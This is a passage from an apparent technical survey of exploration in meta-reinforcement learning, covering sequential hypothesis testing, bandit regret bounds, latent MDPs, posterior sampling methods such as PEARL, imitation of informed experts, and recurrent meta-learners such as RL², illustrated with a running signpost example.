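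A missing task is a more serious problem than a wrong probability, because no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a task that started at zero. Suppose there is a third task, which the agent doesn't know about, in which both A and B lose 9. An agent with a belief of 0.8 in task 1 pulls A, loses 9 and concludes that it must be in task 2. It then pulls B and loses another 9. Neither of the tasks it knows about could have produced both results, so Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero and gives no belief at all. The agent's estimate of the value of information was already wrong before the first pull, because it was based on the assumption that the result would identify the task.

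Trial length is the assumption people are most likely to overlook, because it is often just a setting in the training program. An agent trained on four-step signpost trials takes C every time. In a 100-step trial it would earn 40, whereas reading the sign would earn 97. Lange and Sprekeler found the same problem in their grid: reward per step fell as the lifetime in testing became longer or shorter than the lifetime in training.

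The rule that exploration should come first depends on the agent knowing how long the trial will last. If it knows only the probabilities of different lengths, it may do best to explore later. Suppose that nine signpost trials in ten end after one step and the tenth lasts for 100. The average length is 10.9 steps, well above 5, and reading the sign at once earns 7.9 on average, against 4.36 for always taking C. But taking C first and reading the sign only if there is a second step earns 10 on average. The delay loses only 0.6 in reward in the long trial, and in the short ones the agent avoids giving up reward for information it would never use.

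The standard theory also assumes that the task stays the same throughout the trial. If the task can change, what the agent has learned goes out of date, so the agent can use it only until the next change. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that the typical time between changes would matter in much the same way as the lifetime does, though they did not test this. In the signpost example, the two are equivalent. If the task were redrawn every five steps, and the agent knew when, reading the sign each time would earn exactly as much as never reading it.

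## How much evidence does it take to tell tasks apart?

How much evidence an agent needs depends on how differently the tasks behave and how sure it has to be. In the signpost example, one result from S, A or B is enough to identify the task. Most observations are less conclusive. If a cook burns one pan of onions, the burner may run hot or she may have looked away for too long, so she needs to see how the next few pans turn out to tell which.

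### Testing two hypotheses

Statisticians compare two hypotheses with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. By Bayes' rule, an agent multiplies its prior odds by this ratio to get its new odds. If it starts at even odds, a ratio of 19 brings its belief to 95%. The ratios of independent observations multiply, so the agent can add their logarithms to keep a running total of the evidence.

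The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how fast that total grows. It is the average log likelihood ratio per observation when the first hypothesis, P, is true and the second, Q, is false:

D(P‖Q) = sum over results x of P(x) × log[P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence is zero if each result has the same probability under P as under Q, as with C in the signpost example. It is infinite if some result is possible under P but impossible under Q, as with S, A and B.

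In the test from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), the observer updates the likelihood ratio after each observation and stops when it reaches an upper or lower threshold. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the thresholds are about 19 and 1/19. The log of the ratio then ends near log 19 = 2.94 with probability 0.95 and near −2.94 with probability 0.05, so its average final value is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. Each observation adds D to the log ratio on average, so the expected number of observations is about 2.65/D.

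Suppose each observation is a success or a failure, and the agent has to decide which of two success rates is the true one. The table assumes it is the first.

| Success rates | D | Observations at 5% error | Observations at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.83 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 or 0.5 | 0.020 | 132 | 224 |
| 0.55 or 0.5 | 0.0050 | 529 | 899 |

Halving the gap between the rates, from 0.1 to 0.05, makes the test four times as long. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% lengthens it by only about 70%. The test is shorter on average because the observer can stop early. An observer who had to fix the number of observations in advance would need about 265 to tell 0.6 from 0.5 at 5% error. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Sequential probability ratio test* likewise puts the average reduction in observations at half or more in many cases.

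These figures are approximate because the formula assumes that the running total lands exactly on a threshold. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, proves that no test with these error rates can take fewer observations on average than the formula gives. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, one observation moves the total by at most 0.22, so overshooting the threshold hardly matters. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, each observation moves the total by 1.39. A lead of two successes over failures gives 2.77, just short of the threshold, so the agent needs a lead of three. That takes 4.8 observations on average, with an error rate of 1.5%. Stopping at a lead of two would take 2.9 observations on average, but with an error rate of 5.9%.

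### Choosing the experiment

Wald's observer decides only when to stop, but an agent identifying its task can also choose what to observe. Herman Chernoff studied this problem in *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959). His rule is to find the hypothesis that currently looks most likely and take the action that best separates it from its rivals, including the one hardest to rule out.

Suppose there are three possible tasks, and task 1 is the most likely so far. Action X succeeds 80% of the time in tasks 1 and 3 but 20% of the time in task 2. Action Y succeeds 80% of the time in tasks 1 and 2 but 20% of the time in task 3. Action Z succeeds 80% of the time in task 1 and 30% of the time in the other two. If task 1 is the true task, X provides an average of 0.83 units of evidence per observation against task 2 but none against task 3, and Y does the reverse. Alternating between them averages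 0.42 against each rival task, while Z averages 0.53 against each. Chernoff's rule therefore picks Z, although X and Y are each better against one rival. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) describes the best guaranteed rate of evidence as the value of a game in which the agent chooses a mixture of experiments and an opponent chooses the rival hypothesis.

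Chernoff proved that the rule is close to optimal when the penalty for a mistake is very large compared with the penalty for an observation. His proof requires every action to help distinguish every pair of hypotheses, which rules out an action like C. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes this requirement by having the agent occasionally choose an action at random, regardless of which hypothesis currently seems most likely.

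A second weakness appears when there are many tasks. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) point out that Chernoff's analysis allows for a growing penalty for errors but not for a growing number of hypotheses. For example, suppose an agent faces 1,024 equally likely tasks and can ask yes-or-no questions with almost perfectly reliable answers. The question "is it task 17?" separates task 17 from every other task, so Chernoff's rule favours it as soon as task 17 seems slightly more likely than the others. Asking about one task at a time takes about 500 questions on average, while asking questions that halve the list takes ten. Naghshvar and Javidi propose starting with actions that distinguish all the hypotheses, then switching to Chernoff's rule once one hypothesis is much more likely than the rest.

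### When experiments also earn reward

In these problems the agent is penalized only for time and errors. In reinforcement learning, it also gains or loses reward with each experiment, which changes how much testing is worthwhile.

Suppose the sign in the signpost example is right only 80% of the time, and each reading still gives −2. Telling the tasks apart by the sign is now the 0.8-or-0.2 problem. An agent that reads until it meets the 5% standard, then tries the action it thinks best, earns H − 14.7 on average in a long trial of H steps. Trying A immediately earns H − 5. Reading the sign once and taking the action it indicates also earns H − 5, because that action reveals whether the sign was wrong. The 5% standard makes the agent keep reading for certainty that it would soon get from A or B anyway. With the less reliable sign, exploring beats always taking C only in trials of nine steps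 or more, up from six.

An agent should therefore weigh evidence against the reward it loses by collecting it. A weak test that provides a tenth as much evidence as a strong one is the better choice if it loses less than a tenth as much reward. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) traces such rules through earlier work, including Whittle's 1965 treatment of the cost of switching between experiments. The paper also lets the loss from an action depend on which hypothesis is true, as it does for A and B in the signpost example.

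Actions also move the agent. A statistician can usually run any experiment next, but a robot has to travel to the place where two tasks differ, and the route there may depend on the task.

### Finding the best option or losing little reward

Research on multi-armed bandits has separated two goals that are easy to confuse. Cumulative regret is the total reward an agent loses over all its pulls by not always pulling the best arm. Simple regret applies when the agent explores freely and then recommends one arm: it is the difference in average reward between the best arm and the recommended one. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, prove a lower limit on simple regret that rises as cumulative regret falls. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives it as

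simple regret ≥ exp(−C × cumulative regret), for some constant C > 0

An agent keeps its cumulative regret low by seldom pulling the worse arms, which leaves it with little evidence about them. Suppose two arms succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and the agent has 1,000 pulls. If it divides them equally, it loses 50 successes on average, and the worse arm has about a 0.07% chance of ending with the higher success rate. If only 50 pulls go to the worse arm, the agent loses five successes on average, but that chance rises to about 8%. An agent should aim for an accurate final recommendation if rewards during exploration don't count, and for low cumulative regret if every episode counts. Training it for one of these goals therefore doesn't prepare it well for the other.

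Earning reward and identifying the task don't always conflict. *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973) discusses a two-armed bandit in which the agent knows both success rates but not which arm has which. To collect the most successes, the agent should always pull the arm that is more likely to be the better one. It never needs to give up a success for information, which Chernoff calls surprisingly difficult to prove. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the two arms provide almost equal amounts of evidence, so the agent gains nothing by pulling the one that looks worse. In the signpost example, the agent has to give up reward to explore because the safe action, C, is uninformative.

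### Identifying one of a known set of tasks

*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) extends this analysis to whole environments. It assumes that training has been perfect, so the agent knows the dynamics and rewards of all M possible tasks but not which one it is in. The agent then has N episodes of T steps each. Regret is how much less total reward it earns than an agent told the task, and the bounds must hold in every task rather than on average.

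If the tasks can be arbitrarily similar, an agent that knows the list of them still has worst-case regret that grows with √N, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Mutti and Tamar therefore assume that the tasks are separated, meaning that for every pair of tasks, there is a state and an action after which the probabilities of the next states differ by at least δ in total. They also assume that the agent can reach any state within half an episode on average if it follows a suitable policy.

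Under these assumptions, they adapt an algorithm from earlier work by Chen and colleagues on moving robots from simulation to the real world:

1. Pick two candidate tasks and find the state and action where they differ most.
2. Go there repeatedly, take the action and record what happens.
3. Use the likelihood ratio to eliminate the less likely candidate.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left, then follow its best policy for the rest of the trial.

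Apart from smaller logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of the order of T × M² × log(MN) / δ⁴. The number of episodes, N, now enters only through a logarithm, so the agent loses very little per episode in a long trial. One factor of M comes from the M − 1 eliminations. The other comes from travel, because the agent doesn't know which task it is in and has to try the best route for each remaining candidate.

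Mutti and Tamar also prove a lower bound of the order of T × M × log(N) / δ, for trials up to some maximum length. If an algorithm can rely only on separation, its regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks. For example, suppose task 1 differs from the others only in room 1, task 2 only in room 2, and so on. Every pair of tasks is separated, but an agent can do no better than check the rooms one by one. The environment in their proof also resembles the signpost example, because the nearly optimal actions barely distinguish the tasks and the agent does better to identify its task first through clearly worse actions.

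They then look for kinds of structure that shorten the search. The table leaves out constants, logarithms of the trial length, and the dependence on δ.

| What the agent can rely on | Growth of the regret bound | With 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separation alone | M² | 10,000 |
| K groups of at most G tasks, with a test for each group | K² + G² | 425 for 5 groups of 20 |
| A test that always removes at least a third of the candidates | log M / log 1.5 | about 11 |
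| A set of I policies that together reveal any task | I | 1 if one policy is enough |

A film recommender could group tasks by genre, finding out which genre a new user likes before testing particular films. For revealing policies, Mutti and Tamar give the example of an agent crossing unknown ground in the dark, which can light a torch before choosing a direction. The sign in the signpost example works the same way. Even if it could name any of 1,000 tasks, the agent would need to read it only once, or a few times if it were unreliable. One revealing action can therefore help more than a large reduction in the number of tasks.

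### Learning the tasks as well

The agent in Mutti and Tamar's analysis starts with a perfect list of tasks, which someone has to compile. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that has to learn what the tasks are. At the start of each episode, the environment draws one of M tasks, and the agent isn't told which. The agent looks for the policy that does best without being told the task, including any task inference this requires. In the terms used so far, each episode is a whole trial, and the episodes together are the training.

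In general, finding a near-optimal policy takes impractically many episodes when there are more than a few tasks. With M tasks, n states and k actions, there are cases in which any algorithm needs at least on the order of (nk/M)^M / ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. If nk is 100, the term (nk/M)^M is 2,500 for two tasks, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. The proof uses tasks that work like a combination lock. Only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and only in one of the tasks, and a wrong sequence gives no hint of what was wrong.

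The difficulty disappears if the agent learns at the end of each episode which task it was in. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps separate records for each task and treats rarely tried actions optimistically. Its regret over N episodes is at most of the order of T × n × √(MkTN), compared with the best policy their planning method could find if the tasks were known. The bound no longer grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and four times as many tasks only double it. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. The label comes too late to help the agent act in that episode, but it lets the agent record the experience under the right task. Designers who train agents in simulation can often provide such labels, because their program sets the task.

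Without labels, the agent has to infer them. Kwon and colleagues obtain the same bound if every action in every state distinguishes every pair of tasks by at least δ, the episodes are long enough and the agent starts with a fairly accurate model of each task. In their tests on random problems with seven tasks, 15 states and three actions, an agent with a good starting model did as well as one that received the labels, but an agent with a poor starting model settled on an incorrect model of the tasks and a worse policy.

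Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, determine almost exactly how long the episodes must be under this strong form of separation. An algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of episodes, rather than one that explodes with the size of the problem, can exist only if T is at least of the order of

log(M/ε) / δ²

They also give an algorithm that succeeds when T is slightly above this threshold, without needing a good starting model. The threshold is roughly the time it takes to recognise the task. After t observations, the chance of naming the wrong task is at most M × exp(−δ²t/2), where δ is half the total difference in probabilities. With ten tasks, this guarantees an error of at most 5% after about 265 observations if δ is 0.2, and after about 30 if δ is 0.6. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.2, it takes about 495 observations,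 less than twice as many as with ten. The guarantee is cautious. For two tasks with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it requires about 20 observations, whereas Wald's test takes about five.

These results depend much less on the number of tasks than Mutti and Tamar's lower bound does, because they rest on a much stronger assumption: that every action is informative. The agent then gathers evidence whatever it does. The signpost example breaks this assumption, because C behaves identically in both tasks. Chen and colleagues relax the assumption in part of their analysis, requiring only that the tasks differ under an optimal policy, but they then assume that the agent already knows a suitable policy for exploring. Strong separation therefore removes the hardest part of task-level exploration, deciding to give up reward for information.

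An agent that can recognise its tasks may still be unable to compute the best policy. Chen and colleagues show that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, the time needed to plan over a known list of tasks grows roughly exponentially with the same threshold, log(M/ε)/δ². Longer episodes make the tasks easier to learn but don't make this planning faster.

### What the bounds mean for neural agents

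The lower limits on evidence apply to neural networks too. If an agent has ten observations and must decide between equally likely success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, even the best possible rule is wrong about 37% of the time. A larger network or a better memory can't improve on this without other information about the task. A trained agent may therefore fail to adapt because its trials contain too little evidence.

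The upper bounds transfer less well to trained networks, because they describe algorithms that keep an explicit list of tasks, calculate likelihood ratios and deliberately go to informative states. Training a network to maximise reward may never produce that behaviour, even where the theory shows it would be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues analyse, in a simplified setting, how much training a given method needs to learn it.

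The bounds can also be too pessimistic. Many meta-RL problems have infinitely many tasks, such as one for each possible running speed, and neighbouring tasks are almost impossible to tell apart. A bound that grows with M or 1/δ is then useless, even though a robot that mistakes a target of 2.00 metres per second for 2.01 loses almost no reward.

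## What goes wrong when an agent acts as though it already knew its task?

An agent that acts as though it knew its task takes only actions that are best in some task, so it never does anything purely to find out more. Designers often accept this limit because planning over beliefs is intractable in most problems, whereas finding the best policy for one known task is ordinary reinforcement learning. The same limit affects agents that guess their task and act on the guess, and agents that learn by copying an expert who knows the task.

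### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling is the standard way of acting on a guess. It is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who described it for bandits in 1933. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Keep a belief over the possible tasks, starting from the prior.
2. Draw one task at random, with each task's chance equal to the agent's belief in it.
3. Follow the best policy for that task, usually for a whole episode.
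4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule and return to step 2.

Thompson sampling is simple, and its exploration fades without tuning because the agent draws the true task more often as its belief narrows. The agent also follows through on each guess. A cook who guesses that the spices are in the cellar goes all the way down to look, while one who takes occasional random steps may never get past the kitchen door. For bandits, Humplik and colleagues cite a proof that the regret of Thompson sampling grows as slowly as possible.

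In the signpost example, suppose the agent draws a new guess at its task after every step. It never reads the sign, because S isn't the best action in either task. Its first guess is task 1 or task 2 with equal probability, so it pulls A or B and earns H − 5 in total on average, while reading the sign would earn H − 3. With ten steps, the totals are 5 and 7.

For the same reason, it never takes C, the safe action. In a four-step trial it averages −1, where always taking C would earn 1.6, and it does better than always taking C only in trials of nine steps or more. Its choices don't depend on the length of the trial.

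The guarantees for bandits don't rule out this fault, because they concern how regret grows over a long trial. In 1,000 steps, posterior sampling earns 995 and reading the sign earns 997. But the loss at the start can be much larger if there are more tasks. Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks, each with its own action that gives +1 in that task and −9 in the others, and the sign shows which task the agent faces. Posterior sampling makes 4.5 wrong pulls on average, each earning 10 less than the right one, so in 100 steps it earns an average of 55, compared with 97 for reading the sign.

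The agent also has to keep each guess for the right length of time. If it kept its first guess for five steps of the original ten-step trial, a wrong guess would lose 45 points before the agent could make another, and its average total would fall from 5 to −15.

### PEARL

To use posterior sampling, an agent needs a belief about the task to draw from and a good policy for any task it might draw. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues trained neural networks to provide both. Their method, PEARL, represents the task by a short list of numbers, z, whose meaning it learns during training. An encoder network turns the agent's experience into a belief over z. A policy network then chooses an action based on the current state and one value of z drawn from that belief.

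The encoder looks at each transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) separately. For transition n, it produces a bell curve over z with mean μₙ and variance σₙ². Multiplying these curves gives the belief, which is another bell curve. For each number in z,

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σ_N²

μ = σ² × (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂² + … + μ_N/σ_N²)

An uninformative transition has a large variance, so it hardly changes the belief. Every transition narrows the belief, so ten transitions with a variance of 1 each give a belief with a variance of 0.1. Their order makes no difference, which suits an MDP because the same moves and rewards provide the same evidence in any order. But a bell curve has a single peak, so it is a poor match for a belief such as "anywhere except the places I have already checked".

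In a new task, the agent draws its first z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and keeps it for the whole episode. It then adds the episode's transitions to its evidence, updates its belief and draws a new z.

PEARL trains off-policy, so it reuses stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. Most earlier meta-RL methods discarded such data. Reusing it is difficult because in a new task the encoder will receive only what the current policy collects. Rakelly and colleagues therefore trained the policy on the whole store of experience but gave the encoder only recent data. When they also gave the encoder the whole store, performance fell significantly.

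On six simulated running and walking problems, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50–100% better on five of the six. These scores left out the first two episodes in each new task, so wrong guesses in those episodes didn't lower them. Zintgraf and colleagues later compared methods on similar problems from the first episode onwards. PEARL did well only from the third episode, whereas their own method, VariBAD, adapted during the first. This was true even when the agent only had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. They point out that PEARL was not designed to maximise reward in a single episode.

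Humplik and colleagues, working at the same time as PEARL was developed, also used off-policy training, but they gave their policy a representation of the whole belief instead of a guess. In their early experiments, agents given random draws from the belief did worse. The advantage of reusing data therefore doesn't depend on posterior sampling.

### A goal hidden on a curve

Rakelly and colleagues also tested PEARL on a problem that shows the fault clearly. A simulated robot has to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle, and gets a reward only when it is close. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes on average. It had trained on about a million steps, while an earlier method needed about 100 million, and both received more informative rewards during training. A version of PEARL that computed a single value of z, with no random draw, failed to solve the problem, so guessing worked much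 better here than not exploring.

Five episodes is still slow. An agent that uses posterior sampling picks a point on the curve and walks straight to it. If the goal isn't there, the agent stays there for the rest of the episode, because that is the best policy for the task it sampled. It tries another point in the next episode. An optimal agent walks to the curve and follows it until it finds the goal, then goes directly there in later episodes.

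Suppose the semicircle has a radius of 1, and the robot starts at its centre and can detect the goal from 0.2 away. Each visit to the curve checks a stretch about 0.4 long. The whole curve is 3.14 long, so the robot needs about eight visits to check all of it. If it never checks the same part twice, it finds the goal in the fourth or fifth episode on average. A robot that searches by walking to one end and following the whole curve travels at most 4.1, so it finds the goal in the first episode if the episode is long enough.

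Humplik and colleagues compared their own agent with PEARL's published code on this problem. PEARL tried one point per episode. Their agent searched as much of the curve as it could in each episode, skipped the parts it had already searched, and adapted much faster. The difference also appears when the belief is exact. In Zintgraf and colleagues' grid with a hidden goal, posterior sampling took six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal's position, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent matched it from the second episode.

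Redrawing the task during an episode would stop the robot from waiting at the wrong point, but it can make an agent oscillate between goals. Kamienny, Pirotta and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Learning Adaptive Exploration Strategies in Dynamic Environments Through Informed Policy Regularization*, where they tested an agent that redrew the task at every step.

The test used a maze with two possible goals and a sign showing which one is right. Reaching the right goal gives +1 and the wrong one −1, and either ends the episode. Each episode has a newly drawn task, so the agent can't use what it learned from a mistake in the last one. An agent that guesses and goes straight to a goal averages 0, however many episodes it plays, while one that reads the sign first can always earn 1. When the sign stood between the start and the goals, the posterior-sampling agent could come across it on the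 way. When the sign was behind the start, the agent had no reason to go there, because neither goal lies in that direction.

### Copying an expert who knows the task

An agent that copies an informed expert also doesn't learn to explore, since the expert never needs to. It may do even worse than an agent that uses posterior sampling, which drops a guess when the evidence rules it out. In the lighthouse example from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight there. A student that can't see that far, and chooses each step by what it can see, learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. When the ends are ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end, compared with nine if it picks either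 direction and keeps to it.

More training doesn't solve the problem. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) shows that how often a student can agree with an informed teacher, at best, depends only on how often the same observation goes with different teacher actions. In the signpost example, no student can match the expert's first action more than half the time, whatever its network or training method. DAgger, a method in which the student acts and the expert says what it would do in each situation the student reaches, doesn't solve the problem either. According to *RAIL* (2026), it helps with situations that the recordings don't cover, but the expert's answers still depend on facts the student can't see.

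*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a case in models that answer questions about images. The teacher is given a crop of the relevant part of the image, while the student gets the whole image. The teacher answers immediately, so it "never demonstrates how to look". Reweighting the teacher's examples can't help, because none of them includes the act of looking.

One solution is to give the expert less information. In *Racing the Clock* (2026), robots learn to search buildings for objects. A student learns only an average of routes from an expert that knows where every object is, so the paper also uses an expert that doesn't know what is in a room until it has looked. This expert has to search, so the student can learn how to search from its recordings.

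Another solution is to train the expert to behave in ways the student can copy. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that knows exactly where some boxes are and can reach them without turning. A student with a forward-facing camera has to keep turning to see the next box, so a useful teacher must turn too, even though it doesn't need to. *RAIL*, which uses a version of this approach, reports the best student performance of the methods it compared, but also notes that penalising a teacher for behaviour that is hard to copy can make the teacher perform worse.

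Vuorio and colleagues keep the expert unchanged and add the information missing from its recordings. In the signpost example, the recordings don't show whether reading the sign loses 2 points or 200, so their method requires the designer to supply a prior over the rewards of such exploratory steps. The student uses this prior to decide how much to explore and learns the rest from the expert.

Recordings of goal-directed behaviour can also be useful if the agent doesn't simply copy them. In *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020) trained an agent on the training logs of many ordinary agents, each of which had learned to reach its own goal on a semicircle. The new agent was trained to estimate the future reward of each action from its state and its belief about the task. It learned to search along the semicircle, although most of the logs showed agents going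 straight to a goal. It also earned more reward than PEARL in the first two episodes of a new task, even though PEARL could collect its own data during training.

The method works only if the agent can use the logs to tell the tasks apart. If each agent that produced the logs visited only its own goal, the logs are consistent with both many tasks with one goal each and a single task with goals everywhere. An agent trained on such data believed that the goal was at the first point it reached on the semicircle. Dorfman and colleagues corrected this by adding copies of the recorded journeys with the rewards they would have earned in other tasks. This correction requires knowing the reward functions of the training tasks.

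### Sharing a policy with an informed agent

Kamienny and colleagues developed a method, IMPORT, that learns from an informed agent without copying its actions. It trains two agents together. One receives a description of the task, which an encoder turns into a short numerical code. The other sees only its own history, from which a recurrent network produces a code of the same kind. Both then use the same layers to turn the code and the current state into an action. The training maximises

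return of the uninformed agent + λ × return of the informed agent − β × squared distance between their codes

where λ and β set the weight of each term. Only the uninformed agent is used after training. Because the first term counts its own reward, it can learn to read a sign that the informed agent would ignore. Once it has identified the task, it can use what the informed agent has learned about how to act there.

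Beck and colleagues explain why reusing an informed policy without further training fails. Suppose the goal lies on a circle, as in their example, and the code is the goal's position. An agent that doesn't know where the goal is might estimate its position as the centre, (0, 0), but the informed policy was never trained with a goal there, so its behaviour is undefined. Training the shared policy on both true and estimated positions solves this, because the policy can learn to search when it receives (0, 0). A designer can also start from the informed policy and train it further without the task description. The agent may still need an extra reward for exploring before it collects enough evidence to identify the task.

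The code for "I don't know" must also differ from the code for every real task. If there were a third possible goal at the centre of the circle, a policy that received only the estimated position would get the same input whether the agent knew nothing or was sure the goal was at the centre.

The table gives average rewards over three training runs in two of Kamienny and colleagues' tests. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart whose physical properties vary between tasks. In the bandit, one of ten arms is much better than the rest. In the "changing" versions, a new task replaces the current one with probability 0.05 at each of 100 steps.

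| Method | CartPole, fixed task | CartPole, changing task | Bandit, changing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 93.5 | 85.3 | 41.4 |
| Recurrent network alone | 81.3 | 73.6 | 54.2 |
| IMPORT without matching codes (β = 0) | 90.7 | 69.1 | 57.6 |
| IMPORT with matching codes | 96.4 | 93.4 | 61.4 |

When CartPole's task changed, most of the improvement came from training the two codes to match, and sharing layers alone was not enough. In the maze with the sign behind the start, IMPORT learned slightly faster than the other methods when the agent received its coordinates, but none of the methods solved the maze from camera images.

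The bandit has no sign, so posterior sampling must do badly there for another reason. The agent tries each arm with probability equal to its belief that the arm is best, even if a new task will probably arrive before it can use what it learns. The signpost agent does this too, so when it is 80% sure that it faces task 1, it still pulls B one time in five.

### When the fault is harmless

An agent loses little reward by acting on a guess when trying a behaviour is the best way to find out whether it is right. In CartPole with a fixed task, a few steps of ordinary balancing show how the cart responds, and posterior sampling did almost as well as IMPORT. The same applies when a simulated animal has to find the right running speed, provided it can drop a wrong guess quickly.

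Removing the sign turns the signpost example into a problem of this kind. The agent can then identify the task only by pulling A or B, and in any trial of nine steps or more the Bayes-optimal agent does so immediately. Posterior sampling does the same and earns the same H − 5. In these longer trials, it also loses nothing in the earlier variant where the sign is right only 80% of the time.

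## How can the balance be learned from reward alone?

A designer can let training set the balance between exploration and exploitation. Each trial uses a newly drawn task, the agent keeps its memory throughout the trial, and training adjusts the agent to raise its total reward over the trial. The designer neither tells the agent to explore nor computes a belief for it about which task it faces.

In a ten-step signpost trial, always taking C earns 4, pulling A and acting on the result averages 5, and reading the sign first earns 7. Reading the sign first is also the best way to explore. Training on total reward can therefore teach an agent to explore without a separate reward for exploring, but it often fails when exploring lowers reward at first.

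### What the memory has to hold

An agent's belief depends only on the prior and the states, actions and rewards so far, and its best action depends only on the current state and that belief. A network with a memory of this history therefore has all the information it needs to act optimally. Unlike an ordinary policy, it must receive its past actions and rewards as inputs. In the signpost example, an agent that sees only the state can't distinguish a pull of A that earned +1 from one that lost 9.

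*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training should lead to the optimal policy. The average total reward over many sampled trials estimates the expected total reward under the task distribution, and the policy that maximises this expectation is Bayes-optimal by definition. The network only has to store a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that keeps everything relevant to the decision. For a bandit whose arms either succeed or fail, the number of successes and failures on each arm is enough. For the signpost example, the memory only has to distinguish three cases: task unknown, task 1 and task 2.

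### RL²

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built such an agent from a recurrent network. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It then chooses an action and updates its memory. The agent goes back to a starting state after each episode but keeps its memory until the trial ends. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network's weights on the total discounted reward of the trial, so an action in the first episode gets credit for rewards it makes possible in later ones. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes.

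The table gives the average total reward on bandits whose arms have success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 50 arms and only ten pulls, Thompson sampling does hardly better than chance, because it keeps trying new arms when it has no time to benefit from them. RL² trains for a particular trial length and learns to settle on an arm early. It can slightly outscore the Gittins index in short trials because that index is optimal for endless discounted problems, not for a fixed number of pulls.

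In the longest trials with 50 arms, RL² earned about 5% less than the Gittins index agent. Duan and colleagues traced this gap to the training algorithm. When they trained the same network to copy the Gittins agent's pulls, it matched that agent's score, so the network was capable of the better policy. Copying works here because the Gittins agent has no more information about the task than the network does.

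The pattern was similar in random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes, RL² earned a reward of 156 and the best hand-designed method earned 150. Over 100 episodes, RL² earned 1,914 and the best hand-designed method earned 1,974.

In a third test, the agent had to find a target in a maze from camera images, with two episodes in each maze. Its successful searches took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it was using what it had learned. But it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Results also varied greatly with the random initial weights.

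### How close trained networks come to the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on problems small enough to solve exactly. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per trial, training ten times on each problem. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents in their predictions and the rewards they earned. Separate training runs began differently but converged on the same behaviour.

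Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the recurrent network and the Bayes-optimal agent compute their choices. They fed both the same history, trained a separate network to translate the internal state of one into that of the other, and checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translating the recurrent network's memory into the Bayes-optimal agent's statistics worked well, but the reverse translation was less reliable. They suggest that the recurrent network stores more information than the task requires. For example, when predicting coin tosses, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads provide the same evidence about the coin, but the network may store them differently. Even untrained networks kept usable information about their inputs, so finding task information in a network's memory doesn't show that the network has learned to use it.

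The result is strong evidence that an agent can learn a near-optimal balance from total reward, but only for simple problems. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy and training must converge to it, and Mikulik and colleagues note that either condition may fail in harder problems. Their bandits also have no equivalent of the sign. The agent learns about an arm by pulling it, so it never has to discover an action whose only benefit is information.

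### Leaving the exploring episodes out of the score

RL² normally counts every reward in the trial. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a variant called E-RL², which sets aside the first few episodes for exploration. The agent still sees the rewards in those episodes, since they may help to identify the task, but the training algorithm treats them as zero. The return it uses for an action at step i is

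sum over steps j from i onwards of γʲ × reward at j × χ(j)

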